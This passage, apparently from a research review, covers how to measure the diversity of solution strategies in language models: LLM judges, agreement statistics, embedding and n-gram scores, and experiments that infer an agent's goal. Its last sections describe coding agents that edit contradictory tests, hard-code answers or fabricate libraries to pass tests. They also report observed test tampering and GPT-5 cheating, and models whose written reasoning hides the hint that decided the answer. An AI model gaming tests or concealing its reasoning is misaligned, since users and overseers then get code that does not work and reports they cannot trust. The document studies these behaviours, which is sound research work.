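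| Orney and colleagues | If they have the same overall strategy and the same method at every key step | Yes |

Under Orney and colleagues' rule, for example, a solution that removes an absolute value by splitting the equation into two cases uses a different strategy from one that squares both sides, even if everything else is the same. Hu and colleagues' judge would ignore this difference.

Six correct solutions that Lee and colleagues published show how much the rule matters. In the problem, a triangle ABC has sides AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15. A line from C cuts the angle there in half and meets AB at D, and the task is to find the length of CD. All six solutions start from the theorem that D divides AB in the ratio of the other two sides, which gives AD = 5 and DB = 4. They then find CD in different ways:

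- Four solutions use a ready-made formula for the length of a line that bisects an angle.
- One uses Stewart's theorem, which gives the length of any line from a corner of a triangle to a known point on the opposite side.
- One uses the law of cosines twice, first to find the angle at A and then to find CD.

Under Hu and colleagues' coarse rule, these solutions plausibly share one strategy, locating D and then calculating CD from standard results. Under Orney and colleagues' fine rule, they form three groups of four, one and one, with an effective number of 2.38. Lee and colleagues' rule could give two or three groups. The law of cosines is arguably a different tool, but a judge might treat the ready-made formula and Stewart's theorem as equivalent because the formula follows from the theorem.

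All of these counts are valid, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about training. If a trained model used the ready-made formula every time, the fine count would fall from three to one while the coarse count stayed at one. Which count is more useful depends on where attempts fail. If the model often misplaces D, having three ways to calculate CD won't help, because all of them need the position of D. If it usually places D correctly but gets the formula wrong, the other two ways are valuable.

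### Agreement with people

Lee and colleagues tested their definition on 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems. For each problem, they chose two pairs that they thought shared an approach and two that they thought did not. Seventeen annotators, all with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field, labelled the pairs, and each pair received two independent labels. The two labels matched for 64 pairs, or 80%.

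Annotators guessing at random would have agreed on about half the pairs, so 80% agreement is only 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Agreement was 91% for algebra but 67% both for geometry and for counting and probability, which is only a third of the way. The definition therefore seems much easier to apply in algebra, although there were few pairs in each subject.

The authors settled the 16 disputed pairs themselves and used the result as a reference for testing judges. GPT-5.2 matched the reference on 85% of all pairs, and so did Claude Sonnet 5. The published percentages imply that the two judges made their errors on different pairs:

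| Judge | Matches on the 64 undisputed pairs | Matches on the 16 disputed pairs | Total matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 6 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 | 11 | 68 |

GPT-5.2 was very reliable where people agreed, but where they disagreed it matched the authors' decision less than half the time. Sixteen pairs are too few to show which judge is better on hard cases, but the results suggest that a judge's overall accuracy depends heavily on how many borderline pairs a set contains.

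The judge's 85% is its agreement with the final reference, while the annotators' 80% is their agreement with each other, so the two figures are not directly comparable, although Lee and colleagues describe them as such. On each disputed pair, one of the two annotators must have matched the reference. On average, an annotator therefore matched it on 64 + 8 = 72 pairs, or 90%. This comparison favours the annotators, since their own labels determined most of the reference, but it provides no evidence that the judge is better than a person.

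Li and colleagues' classifier for mathematics was 89% accurate on 200 held-out examples, but Llama-3.3-70B supplied the correct answers, so this figure measures how well the classifier imitates that larger model. They compared a similar classifier with human labels on creative and other open-ended prompts, where it was 78% accurate. Those labels recorded whether two responses meant the same thing, not whether two solutions used the same method.

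A second judge can show which results depend on the choice of judge. When Lee and colleagues repeated their analysis with Claude Sonnet 5, both judges counted more strategies in the original 3B model than in any of four trained versions, but they ranked the trained versions differently. The trained version with the most strategies under GPT-5.2 (1.88 per 16 correct solutions) had the fewest under Claude Sonnet 5 (1.71). The evidence that training reduced the number of strategies is therefore stronger than the evidence that any of these training methods preserves more of them than another.

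### Agreement between two groupings

Agreement is harder to define for groups than for pairs, because two judges may label their groups differently or find different numbers of groups. The Rand index solves this by measuring the share of all solution pairs that both judges put in the same group or both put in different groups.

Suppose one judge sorts the six triangle solutions into groups of four, one and one, and another judge does the same except for putting Stewart's theorem with the ready-made formula. Of the 15 pairs of solutions, both judges put the same 6 together and keep the same 5 apart, so the Rand index is 11/15, or 0.73.

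Some of this agreement would occur by chance. The adjusted Rand index corrects for it:

adjusted Rand index = (m − e) / [(a + b)/2 − e], where e = a × b / T

Here a and b are the numbers of pairs that each judge puts together, m is the number that both put together, and T is the total number of pairs. The value e is what m would be on average if the judges kept their group sizes but assigned solutions to groups at random. In the example, a is 6, b is 10, m is 6 and T is 15, so e is 4 and the index is (6 − 4)/(8 − 4), or 0.5.

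If the other judge follows the coarse rule and puts all six solutions in one group, b is 15 and e is 6, so the index is 0 even though neither judge guessed. A low value can therefore mean that the judges are unreliable or that they consistently apply different rules.

Yeo and colleagues' two judges grouped solutions in broadly similar ways, but with clear differences (index of 0.72). Both judges worked from the same summaries, so if a summary left out the decisive step, both would miss it and their shared error would count as agreement. A stricter test would have each judge write its own summaries and would also compare the judges' groups with groups made by people.

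### Groups that depend on the rest of the set

Pairwise verdicts don't always sort solutions into clear groups. A judge could reasonably decide that the ready-made formula and Stewart's theorem are the same strategy, since the formula follows from the theorem. It could also match Stewart's theorem with the law of cosines, since the usual proof of the theorem applies that law twice. But it might call the ready-made formula and the law of cosines different. If researchers group all solutions connected by a chain of "same" verdicts, they count one strategy. They count two if every pair in a group must match, and Stewart's theorem could then be grouped with either of the others.

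Random errors cause the same trouble. Suppose each verdict is right 89% of the time and errors are independent. If eight solutions all use the same strategy, all 28 pairwise verdicts will be right only about 4% of the time. If four solutions use one strategy and four use another, 16 pairs contain one solution of each kind, and a wrong verdict on any of these pairs links the two groups. This will happen about 85% of the time, so a researcher who joined chains of linked solutions would usually count one strategy instead of two. Averaging the verdicts is safer because one error changes the score only slightly.

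A judge that divides a whole set always produces consistent groups, but whether it puts two solutions together may depend on what else is in the set. Petrov and colleagues tested this by having a model group all the solutions to a problem, then group random subsets of them from scratch. For human and model solutions combined, the original and new groupings agreed on 88.6% of pairs (the Rand index) when the model read summaries and 79.4% when it read full solutions. Keyword lists scored about the same as full solutions, at 80.0%, probably because they contain too little information.

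Some of these changes may be variation between runs of the same judge rather than an effect of the set. Consistency also doesn't show that the groups are right, since a judge that always put everything in one group would score 100%. Petrov and colleagues inspected the groups to rule this out. They did not test the groups against a correct grouping because they believe no single correct grouping exists.

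The order of the solutions can also change the result. Petrov and colleagues list sensitivity to position among the known biases of language model judges. In Lee and colleagues' procedure, the order can also determine which solutions share a batch. Suppose the judge groups the ready-made formula with Stewart's theorem in one batch, and the law of cosines is in another. If the formula represents its group in the final round, the judge may keep it apart from the law of cosines and report two strategies, but if Stewart's theorem represents the group, the judge may merge all three solutions into one strategy. In the final round, the judge can join groups that were wrongly separated across batches, but it can't split a group that it wrongly merged within a batch. Researchers can measure the effect of order by shuffling the solutions and repeating the procedure.

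Invented distinctions become a bigger problem as sets grow. If a judge wrongly gives a solution its own group 3% of the time, it will create about 0.5 extra groups on average for 16 solutions with the same strategy, and about 1.9 for 64. These false groups contain one solution each, so the corrections for unseen strategies would make the overcount worse.

A prompt's wording may encourage such distinctions. Hu and colleagues' mathematics prompt mentions that the solutions may all use different approaches, but not that they may all use the same one. The sample answer in their physics prompt divides four solutions into three groups. Either could lead a judge to split solutions into more groups, despite the coarse grouping rule in both prompts.

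Meaningless outputs are another source of false strategies, since no two of them share a method. Orney and colleagues found that models in training sometimes produced unintelligible text or stated an answer without any reasoning. Their judge puts all such outputs in a group numbered 100, which lets the researchers track them. Grouping them is especially important when the judge's verdicts serve as a training reward, because a model could otherwise earn the reward with nonsense.

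### Problems that allow only one method

Some problems have only one reasonable method. If a judge finds one strategy in 32 solutions to such a problem, we learn nothing about the model's diversity, and if it finds three, it has probably separated solutions that use the same method. Lee and colleagues therefore screened their problems before measuring diversity. They removed problems that a 4B model solved in less than a fifth of its attempts, and problems with very short solutions. GPT-5.2 then proposed four plans for each remaining problem, and the 4B model tried each plan eight times. Lee and colleagues kept a plan if at least one attempt was correct. Finally, GPT-5.2 checked whether the remaining plans were really different, and they kept each problem that had at least three different plans.

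How many problems passed depended strongly on the source:

| Source | Problems that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 9 of 1,319 | 0.7% |
| MATH, competition problems | 2,469 of 7,500 | 32.9% |
| OlympiadBench, harder competition problems | 328 of 675 | 48.6% |

GSM8K is therefore a poor choice for measuring strategies at this level of detail. The share is low partly because the screening removes short solutions and partly because simple arithmetic leaves little room for a different approach.

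Screening makes a strategy count easier to interpret, but the count then covers only the selected problems, which will have more strategies on average than mathematics problems in general. The selection also depends on the solver, because a plan that is too hard for the 4B model doesn't count as an alternative. When Lee and colleagues repeated the screening with a stronger solver, they found 30 problems that had several workable approaches but had failed the original screening.

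The screening judge also separates approaches more finely than the grouping judge. It is prompted not to merge plans merely because they belong to the same area of mathematics, and to treat a different interpretation as a different approach. The grouping judge is prompted to favour merging when in doubt. A problem can therefore enter the set with three approaches that the grouping judge would count as two, so a model that used all three would appear to have missed one.

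### What the text shows about the computation

A strategy label describes what a model wrote, which may differ from how it arrived at the answer. Petrov and colleagues label only the final response, because users don't see the preceding reasoning and closed models don't release it. Hu and colleagues' judge also reads the reasoning. If the reasoning starts with coordinates but switches to a symmetry argument, the final response may contain only the symmetry argument. The same run could then get different labels in the two studies.

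A solution can mention a technique without using it, even in its final text. Petrov and colleagues asked models to solve problems with a particular technique and had GPT-OSS-120B label whether each solution used it. GPT-5.4 gave a different label for 14 of 100 correct solutions. The researchers found that GPT-OSS-120B's label was wrong in nine of these cases, where the requested technique had led to a dead end or played only a minor part.

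The triangle solutions contain an example of idle text. Four of the six mention that the triangle has a right angle, and two of them put it at the wrong corner. The mistake doesn't affect the solutions because none of them uses the right angle. Using it would have given a shorter method, since CD is the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs 12 and 4, so its length is √(144 + 16), or √160. A judge that treated the remark as part of the method would separate these four solutions from the other two, even though the remark played no part in the derivation.

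A correct answer can also follow an argument that doesn't support it. In a sample of 200 solutions, Petrov and colleagues compared a check of the final answer with GPT-5.4's judgment of the whole proof. The two agreed on 73% of the solutions. Adding a check that every step was justified raised agreement to 91.5%. A study that selects solutions by their final answers may therefore assign strategy labels to some invalid arguments.

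The written reasoning may also leave out what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, a judge working from the reasoning would have labelled a method that explained the answer only partly, if at all.

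These were models from early 2025, and a hint offers a shortcut that most mathematics problems lack. In a long derivation, later steps usually need numbers from earlier ones, so the text is more likely to reflect how the model found the answer. Lee and colleagues also found that sets with more strategies gain more from repeated attempts, which suggests that the strategies affect the results. But none of this shows that a particular label describes the computation that produced the answer.

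Changing the problem would test this more directly. Suppose D is still a known point on AB, but CD no longer bisects the angle at C. The ready-made formula now gives the wrong length, while Stewart's theorem and the law of cosines still work. A model that relies on the formula should make mistakes or switch to another method. If a model still writes out the formula but gives the correct length, it can't be using the formula to find the answer.

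## Tests of automatic scores against known differences

Researchers can test a diversity score by building pairs of sample sets in which one set is more varied by construction, then checking whether the score ranks each pair correctly. Random ranking would be correct for half the pairs on average. The result depends heavily on how the sets differ. A set with more ideas usually has more varied wording too, so a score may rank the pair correctly even if it measures only wording.

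### Varying the temperature or the ideas

Tevet and Berant (2020) introduced this design in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, using three tasks: ending a short story, replying to an online comment and continuing a three-word prompt. In their temperature test, small language models wrote ten responses to each prompt at temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. Tevet and Berant evaluated each score by its rank correlation with temperature, which is 1 if the score always rises with temperature and 0 if there is no overall trend.

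In their content test, crowd workers wrote five responses to a prompt, making the content as different as they could. Each worker then picked one response and reworded it five times without changing its content. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", a set with several ideas includes "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while a set with one idea includes "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". Each task had 100 sets of each kind. The result for each score is the share of sets it sorts correctly with the best possible cut-off.

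| Score | Temperature: stories | Temperature: replies | Temperature: prompts | Content: stories | Content: replies | Content: prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Cosine of n-gram counts | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 77% | 66% | 67% |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 77% | 74% | 69% |
| BERT-STS | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 78% | 72% | 82% |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 90% | 79% | 81% |
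| Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 95% | 81% | 89% |

BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual words, Sentence-BERT compares the embeddings of whole sentences, and BERT-STS is a model trained to rate how similar two sentences are. Each human rating is the average of ten people's ratings of a whole set.

Distinct-n follows temperature more closely than people's judgements of diversity do, but Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes wording, so this result does not show that distinct-n detects differences in ideas. At a temperature of 0.25, four of five endings to a story about a neighbour's house were "It was a fire." At 1.1, the endings had more varied words, but one began "Several shells, the fire department came just in time", which adds no sensible idea. Distinct-n's correlation on the prompts also fell from 0.91 to 0.61 when the researchers kept the temperature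 fixed and varied how many of the most probable tokens the model could choose from.

In the content test, people did best on all three tasks, and Sentence-BERT came closest overall. Distinct-n still did better than guessing, because expressing new ideas almost always requires new words. Tevet and Berant therefore collected 6,000 sets and selected 3,000 in which distinct-n did not correlate with the number of ideas. All the scores based on language models did worse on this selection. For replies, the best of them correlated with the kind of set at 0.60, compared with 0.70 for human ratings.

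The content test is also easy because it compares one idea with about five. A score could pass it and still be unable to distinguish two ideas from three.

### Paraphrases and nonsense

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, varied the sets in smaller steps. Their main task is to write plausible sentences that contain given words, such as "dog", "park" and "couple". A language model wrote four sentences for each group of words, and the researchers then replaced some of the sentences with paraphrases of others. They also made low-quality sets by asking for grammatical nonsense or by shuffling words. These are the average scores for sets from GPT-4-turbo, with higher values meaning more diversity:

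| Set of four sentences | 1 − Self-BLEU | Distinct-4 | Cosine distance | Vendi score from embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 2.01 |
| Three originals and one paraphrase | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 1.76 |
| Two originals, each with a paraphrase | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| Two originals, one with two paraphrases | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 1.55 |
| Grammatical nonsense | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 2.63 |
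| Nouns shuffled | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.09 |
| All words shuffled | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 2.04 |

All four scores fall when paraphrases replace original sentences, although distinct-4 hardly changes. If the four original sentences express four different ideas, the effective numbers of ideas in the first four rows are 4, 2.83, 2 and 1.75. The Vendi score ranks these sets correctly, but it falls only from 2.01 to 1.55.

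Low-quality text scores at least as high as the original sentences almost everywhere in the table. The word-based scores are highest when all the words are shuffled, because shuffling breaks up the phrases the sentences shared. Shuffling barely changes the embedding scores, but grammatical nonsense raises them sharply.

The researchers also measured how often each score picked the more diverse of two sets of similar quality. GPT-4o supplied the reference by rating each set from 1 to 5. (When asked simply to choose the more diverse set, it had picked whichever came second 87% of the time.) Its preferences matched those of five trained annotators in 80.6% of cases on average. These are the accuracies for GPT-4-turbo's sets:

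| Score | All sets | High-quality sets | Low-quality sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, sequences of up to three words | 48.4% | 73.5% | 27.6% |
| Vendi score from n-grams | 49.0% | 73.4% | 28.8% |
| Distinct-4 | 64.0% | 61.7% | 65.9% |
| Cosine distance | 76.9% | 72.3% | 80.7% |
| Vendi score from embeddings | 79.3% | 77.7% | 80.6% |

Self-BLEU was slightly more accurate than cosine distance on high-quality sets. It did poorly overall because, on low-quality sets, it ranked nearly three quarters of the pairs in the wrong order. It isn't clear why distinct-4 didn't do the same, since on average both scores rise from nonsense to shuffled nouns to fully shuffled words.

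The figures for low-quality sets also depend on the definition of diversity behind the reference judgments. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to count nonsense as diversity, so a score's accuracy on these sets partly measures how closely it matches GPT-4o's judgments of quality.

Even without deliberate corruption, the advantage of embeddings over Self-BLEU varied between tasks. When models explained why an absurd statement makes no sense, Self-BLEU was right for 77.3% of pairs and embedding cosine distance for 76.4%. When models described relationships between two concepts, Self-BLEU was right for 59.7% and cosine distance for 66.6%.

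### Solutions to the same mathematics problem

Correct solutions to a mathematics problem have more in common than story endings do, because they restate the same conditions, use many of the same symbols and end with the same answer. Lee and colleagues measured this overlap in the 20 problems for which they had human labels. For each word in a solution, they calculated the share of correct solutions that contained it, then averaged these shares. The median overlap across problems was 61.2%. The figure includes words such as "the", so not all of the overlap comes from the mathematical set-up.

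They then split the problems at the median overlap. Both two-word n-gram distance and cosine distance were much worse at separating same-method pairs from different-method pairs in the high-overlap half. Each half contained only about ten problems, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but there is a simple reason to expect an effect.

Suppose every solution contains 100 distinct two-word sequences, 90 of which come from set-up text that all solutions share. Two solutions with different methods share only these 90 out of 110, so their n-gram distance is 1 − 90/110, or 0.18. If two solutions with the same method also share half of their remaining sequences, their distance is 1 − 95/105, or 0.10. Without the set-up text, the distances would be 1 and 0.67. The shared text therefore reduces the gap between the two distances from 0.33 to 0.09.

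A little rewording can now reverse the order of the distances. If the model phrases ten of the shared sequences differently in one of the two same-method solutions, those solutions share only 85 sequences out of 115. Their distance rises to 0.26, more than the distance between the solutions that use different methods.

Lee and colleagues found a case like this among actual solutions. Two used the discriminant, which shows how many real roots a quadratic has, but arranged the algebra differently. A third used a different method, with notation similar to one of the first two. Both n-gram distance and cosine distance were larger between the two discriminant solutions than between the two with similar notation.

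To test rewording systematically, the researchers made three paraphrases of each solution with small changes of wording or notation, such as mx − y + b = 0 in place of y = mx + b. In further versions, they also changed the presentation, for example from compact to wordy. The small changes alone reversed the order of the distances, and changing the presentation added little. However, deliberate paraphrases may differ more than a model's ordinary samples do, so the test doesn't show how often rewording distorts a score in practice.

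### One additional method

Lee and colleagues ran a ranking test on unaltered solutions, which is closer to ordinary use. They sampled 32 solutions to each problem from each of three models that had only been pretrained, and an LLM judge grouped the correct ones by method. They then built pairs of four-solution sets, with one set covering exactly one more method than the other. They made 500 comparisons per problem and counted how often each score was higher for the set with more methods.

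| Comparison | Solutions per method in the less varied set | Solutions per method in the more varied set | Pairs of solutions with different methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method against two | 4 | 2, 2 | 0 of 6 against 4 of 6 |
| Two against three | 2, 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 4 of 6 against 5 of 6 |
| Three against four | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 of 6 against 6 of 6 |

The study tested n-gram distance, Self-BLEU, cosine distance, the ratio of distinct equations and Reasoning Path Divergence (RPD). All five separated one method from two well, but were much less accurate at separating two from three or three from four. The same pattern appeared with harder competition problems and, for cosine distance, with four other embedding models.

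Part of this drop comes from how the sets are built. Going from one method to two makes four of the six pairs differ in method, whereas each later step adds only one such pair. The signal in an average pairwise distance is therefore about a quarter as large, while the noise from wording remains. Errors by the judge may also matter more in the later comparisons. If it wrongly splits one method into two, a set labelled as having four methods may have only three. Still, a distance that responded only to method would rank every correctly labelled pair of sets in the right order.

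The researchers also compared individual pairs of solutions, which removes the effect of averaging over a set. Cosine distance was the weakest measure for all three models, and n-gram distance was the strongest for two of them. RPD did no better than counting shared two-word sequences, even though it uses a language model to summarise the steps. Its summaries may keep the set-up that the solutions share, so most steps match even when the methods differ.

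These finer comparisons matter because models rarely use many methods on one problem. Even before RLVR, Lee and colleagues' 3B model averaged only about two methods across 16 correct solutions, so preserving one more or one fewer during training makes a large difference. The surface scores are least reliable at detecting a one-method difference once a set contains two methods.

### Why embedding scores do better on research ideas

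In other domains, embedding scores agree well with human judgments. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), groups of language-model agents discussed a topic and wrote research proposals. Five doctoral students in AI compared pairs of proposal sets without knowing which system had produced them, and chose the set with more diverse ideas. The Vendi score matched the majority's choice in 87% of comparisons, a score based on similarity to the average embedding in 82%, and mean pairwise cosine distance in 81%.

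Several differences from mathematics probably contribute to this result. Proposals about training data and model architecture use different technical terms throughout, so their embeddings reflect the difference in ideas, whereas the method in a mathematical solution may be visible in only a few lines. Chen and colleagues also required every proposal to have a title, background, hypothesis and outline of methods, which reduces differences in style and length.

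Their comparison may also have been easier. The sets came from different ways of organising the agents, some of which differed greatly in average Vendi score, from 4.65 for interdisciplinary groups of experts to 8.08 for groups of junior researchers. Nobody fixed the number of ideas in each set, so the 87% doesn't show whether the Vendi score can detect one additional idea. The comparison is closer to distinguishing one method from two, which surface scores also do well in mathematics.

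A score that works for research proposals may therefore fail for code. Two repairs to the leap-year function share its name, its surrounding module and the failing test, and may differ only in one condition or one library call. This makes them more like mathematical solutions than proposals.

### Whether more methods lead to better results

To measure how much additional methods help, Lee and colleagues gave solution plans written by GPT-5.2 to three models, which solved each problem several times with each plan. They then assembled sets of solutions from one, two or four plans, keeping the set size and the expected accuracy per solution the same.

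They scored each set by pass@k and by two ways of choosing a single answer. Majority voting takes the most common final answer. Best-of-N takes the answer from the solution that a separate model rates highest, and here that model rated each solution by its weakest step. With 16 solutions per set, the results were:

| Model | Use of the set | One plan | Two plans | Four plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
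| Qwen2.5-3B | Majority voting | 58.1% | 62.9% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Best-of-N | 67.0% | 70.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Pass@16 | 81.7% | 84.6% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Majority voting | 45.0% | 51.4% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Best-of-N | 46.5% | 51.4% | 54.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Pass@16 | 69.3% | 74.1% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Majority voting | 65.2% | 69.6% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Best-of-N | 72.6% | 76.3% | 78.8% |
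| GPT-4o-mini | Pass@16 | 83.9% | 87.3% | 89.2% |

Combining plans helps when nobody knows in advance which plan is better. Suppose one plan succeeds in 90% of attempts and another in 10%. Four attempts with one randomly chosen plan include a correct solution about 67% of the time, because the worse plan is chosen half the time. Two attempts with each plan include a correct solution about 99% of the time. The average success rate per attempt is 50% in both cases.

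This calculation also weakens the pass@k result as evidence about methods. Mixing plans never lowers expected pass@k, and raises it whenever the plans have different success rates. Mixing prompts that differ only in wording would have the same effect if some wordings worked better than others. With majority voting and best-of-N, mixing is not guaranteed to avoid lowering performance, so gains there are more informative.

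The gains also depended on which model wrote the plans. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own, using four plans instead of one raised its majority-voting accuracy from 67.4% to 69.8%, compared with 65.2% to 71.6% with GPT-5.2's plans. Best-of-N accuracy rose only from 74.6% to 75.8%, which was not statistically significant.

In a separate experiment that controlled for presentation, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a 4B model on replies that each contained three correct solutions. One copy learned from replies with three methods, and the other from replies that presented one method in three formats. The two copies were almost equally accurate when they wrote a single solution (69.0% and 68.3%). When they wrote three solutions to competition problems from OlympiadBench, the copy trained on several methods averaged 67.6% and the other 55.5%.

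However, the share of problems with at least one correct solution differed much less, at 69.8% and 65.8%. Most of the advantage therefore came from getting all three solutions right, rather than from solving problems the other copy missed. The solutions appeared in one reply, so the model may have used a second method to check the first, or repeated its earlier answer. On problems from AIME, another competition, the copy trained on several methods had the higher average (50.0% against 47.8%) but solved slightly fewer problems at least once (56.7% against 58.3%).

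Additional methods should help only if the model can carry them out. On problems where the 4B model could complete at least three different plans, training on several methods beat training on several formats by 11.7 percentage points. On 30 problems where only a stronger model could do so, the advantage was 3.5 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 7.5). *Your Model Diversity, Not Method, Determines Reasoning Strategy* makes a related theoretical argument that whether to try new approaches or refine a promising one depends on how the particular model spreads its probability over approaches.

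These experiments support using counts, but they don't show that the automatic scores can replace them. Lee and colleagues varied the number of plans but did not test whether sets with a higher Vendi score or n-gram distance gained as much.

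## Experiments on which goal a model pursues

A judge can label a solution's strategy by reading the solution, but can't always identify the agent's goal that way. An agent might repair a leap-year function to make the code work or to make a test pass, and the repaired function is consistent with either goal. Researchers therefore have to observe what the agent does when the two goals require different actions.

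### Why one behaviour fits several goals

Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer an agent's objective from its actions. They represent the objective as a reward function, which assigns a number to every combination of situation, action and result. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse how much an observer can learn about the reward function from a policy. Even an observer who knows the whole policy usually can't determine the reward function, because several reward functions lead to the same policy.

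Suppose one reward function gives a point for correct code, another gives a point for a passing test, and both subtract a little for effort. If repairing the leap-year function is the easiest way to pass the test, the repair is the best action under both. Optimal behaviour also reveals only the agent's first choice, not how it ranks the alternatives. If an agent that repairs the function on every run couldn't make the repair, it might report the problem or hard-code the answer.

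Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity matters once the consequences of actions change. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 1,001 for A and −999 for B, so the agent behaves identically under both. If the probability of A drops to 49%, the action is still worth 1 under the first reward function but −19 under the second. Under the standard models of how rewards determine behaviour, a reward function inferred in one environment can therefore be completely wrong in a very similar one. They prove a similar result for changes in how much the agent discounts later rewards.

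Changing the environment is also the remedy, since observations from several environments rule out reward functions that fit only some of them. An experimenter who can design environments freely can in principle identify the goal, but only if the agent sees its whole environment, acts optimally and generalises perfectly, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Language models are unlikely to meet these conditions, so experiments on them can make some candidate goals implausible but can't identify one goal with certainty.

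### Changing the circumstances of the failing test

For the leap-year agent, several changes would separate the two candidate goals:

| Situation | If the agent aims for working code | If the agent aims for a passing test |
|---|---|---|
| The function is wrong and easy to repair | Repairs the function | Repairs the function |
| The test contradicts the written specification | Keeps the code correct and reports the conflict | Edits the test or hard-codes the answer |
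| The code needs a library that doesn't exist | Reports that the task is impossible | Writes a fake library that satisfies the test |
| The test already passes, but the function is wrong about 2100 | Repairs the function | Changes nothing |

Zhong and colleagues used the second situation. The third is an impossible task. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) explains that such tasks are useful because they have no valid solution, so any reported success must come from an unintended shortcut.

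This reasoning holds only if the task is impossible. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a way to check this before any agent attempts the task. A language model that can't see the tests reads the task description and the existing code, then writes a specification in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If no program could satisfy both the specification and the tests, Lean can certify the conflict. But if the specification is wrong, for example because the model misread the description, the proof doesn't show that the task itself is impossible.

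Even when the conflict is real, other explanations are possible. The agent may not notice the contradiction, or it may take the test as the better guide to what the user wants.

Mixed results are also ambiguous. Suppose the agent edits a contradictory test in half of its runs. The runs may divide between two goals, or every run may follow the same rule of choosing at random when the instructions conflict. Putting two such conflicts in each run would help separate these possibilities. If each run has a stable goal, the agent should edit both tests in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. If it chooses afresh each time, it should edit exactly one test in about half of the runs. Even this experiment could mislead if the agent repeats whatever it did first.

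### Underspecified programming tasks

When an instruction leaves the outcome open, a model can aim for different outcomes in different runs. Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested how often this happens in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. They gave three models 378 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark, in versions with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions.

One of the original tasks already has this flaw. The task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers with text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number, whether or not it is an integer, but the benchmark's tests require the largest integer.

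Richter and Papadakis sampled programs at a temperature of 0.8 and counted two programs as having the same reading of the task if they gave the same output for every test input. The table shows the share of tasks for which all sampled programs had the same reading, with 10 and 25 samples.

| Model | Ambiguous | Incomplete | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.8% → 52.6% | 66.1% → 59.5% | 64.6% → 61.6% |
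| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.3% → 43.9% | 56.1% → 48.4% | 57.1% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.0% → 23.8% | 50.3% → 43.4% | 57.4% → 50.0% |

With 10 samples, between 50.3% and 73.0% of the tasks gave only one reading. With 25 samples, the range was 23.8% to 61.6%. One model's figure fell from 73.0% to 23.8% on the same tasks. Every other figure fell by less than eight percentage points, so the larger drop may be a peculiarity of that run.

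Ten matching programs are weak evidence that a model has only one reading. The upper bound for a strategy that never appears in a sample, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), also applies to readings. After ten matching programs, the chance that the next program will follow another reading could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. After 25, the upper bound is about 11%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 samples, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over $391 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 378 tasks.

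The measure can also make a model look more varied than it is, because a program with a bug may behave differently from the others without reflecting a different reading of the task. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, the ten sampled programs showed more than one behaviour for about half of the tasks. Many of these differences probably came from mistakes, since the models solved only 34% to 48% of the tasks in ten attempts.

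Agreement doesn't show that the shared reading is correct, either. All ten programs behaved in the same wrong way on 23% to 55% of the underspecified MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw, compared with about 10% of tasks with the original descriptions. Coding tools that ask the user a question only when sampled programs disagree will ask nothing in these cases.

### Whether a reading is a goal

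The largest integer and the largest number are different outcomes, so in a narrow sense programs that return them have different goals. But the same broader goal, to write what the user wants, could produce both. The runs would then differ only in the model's belief about what the user wants.

Giving the model the missing information can separate the two cases. If it switches to the intended reading, the earlier one was probably a mistaken belief. GPT-4.1-mini solved 36.4% of the ambiguous tasks on the first attempt but 75.8% of the same tasks with their original descriptions. Richter and Papadakis also simulated conversations in which the model asked questions when its programs disagreed, and another model with access to the intended program answered them. This raised the success rate on the ambiguous tasks to 51.3%. Both results suggest that many wrong readings were beliefs that the model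 would revise if given more information.

Some of the test tampering that Zhong and colleagues observed may have the same explanation. In one version of their puzzles, stricter instructions almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating. An agent whose fixed goal was to pass tests would have had less reason to stop.

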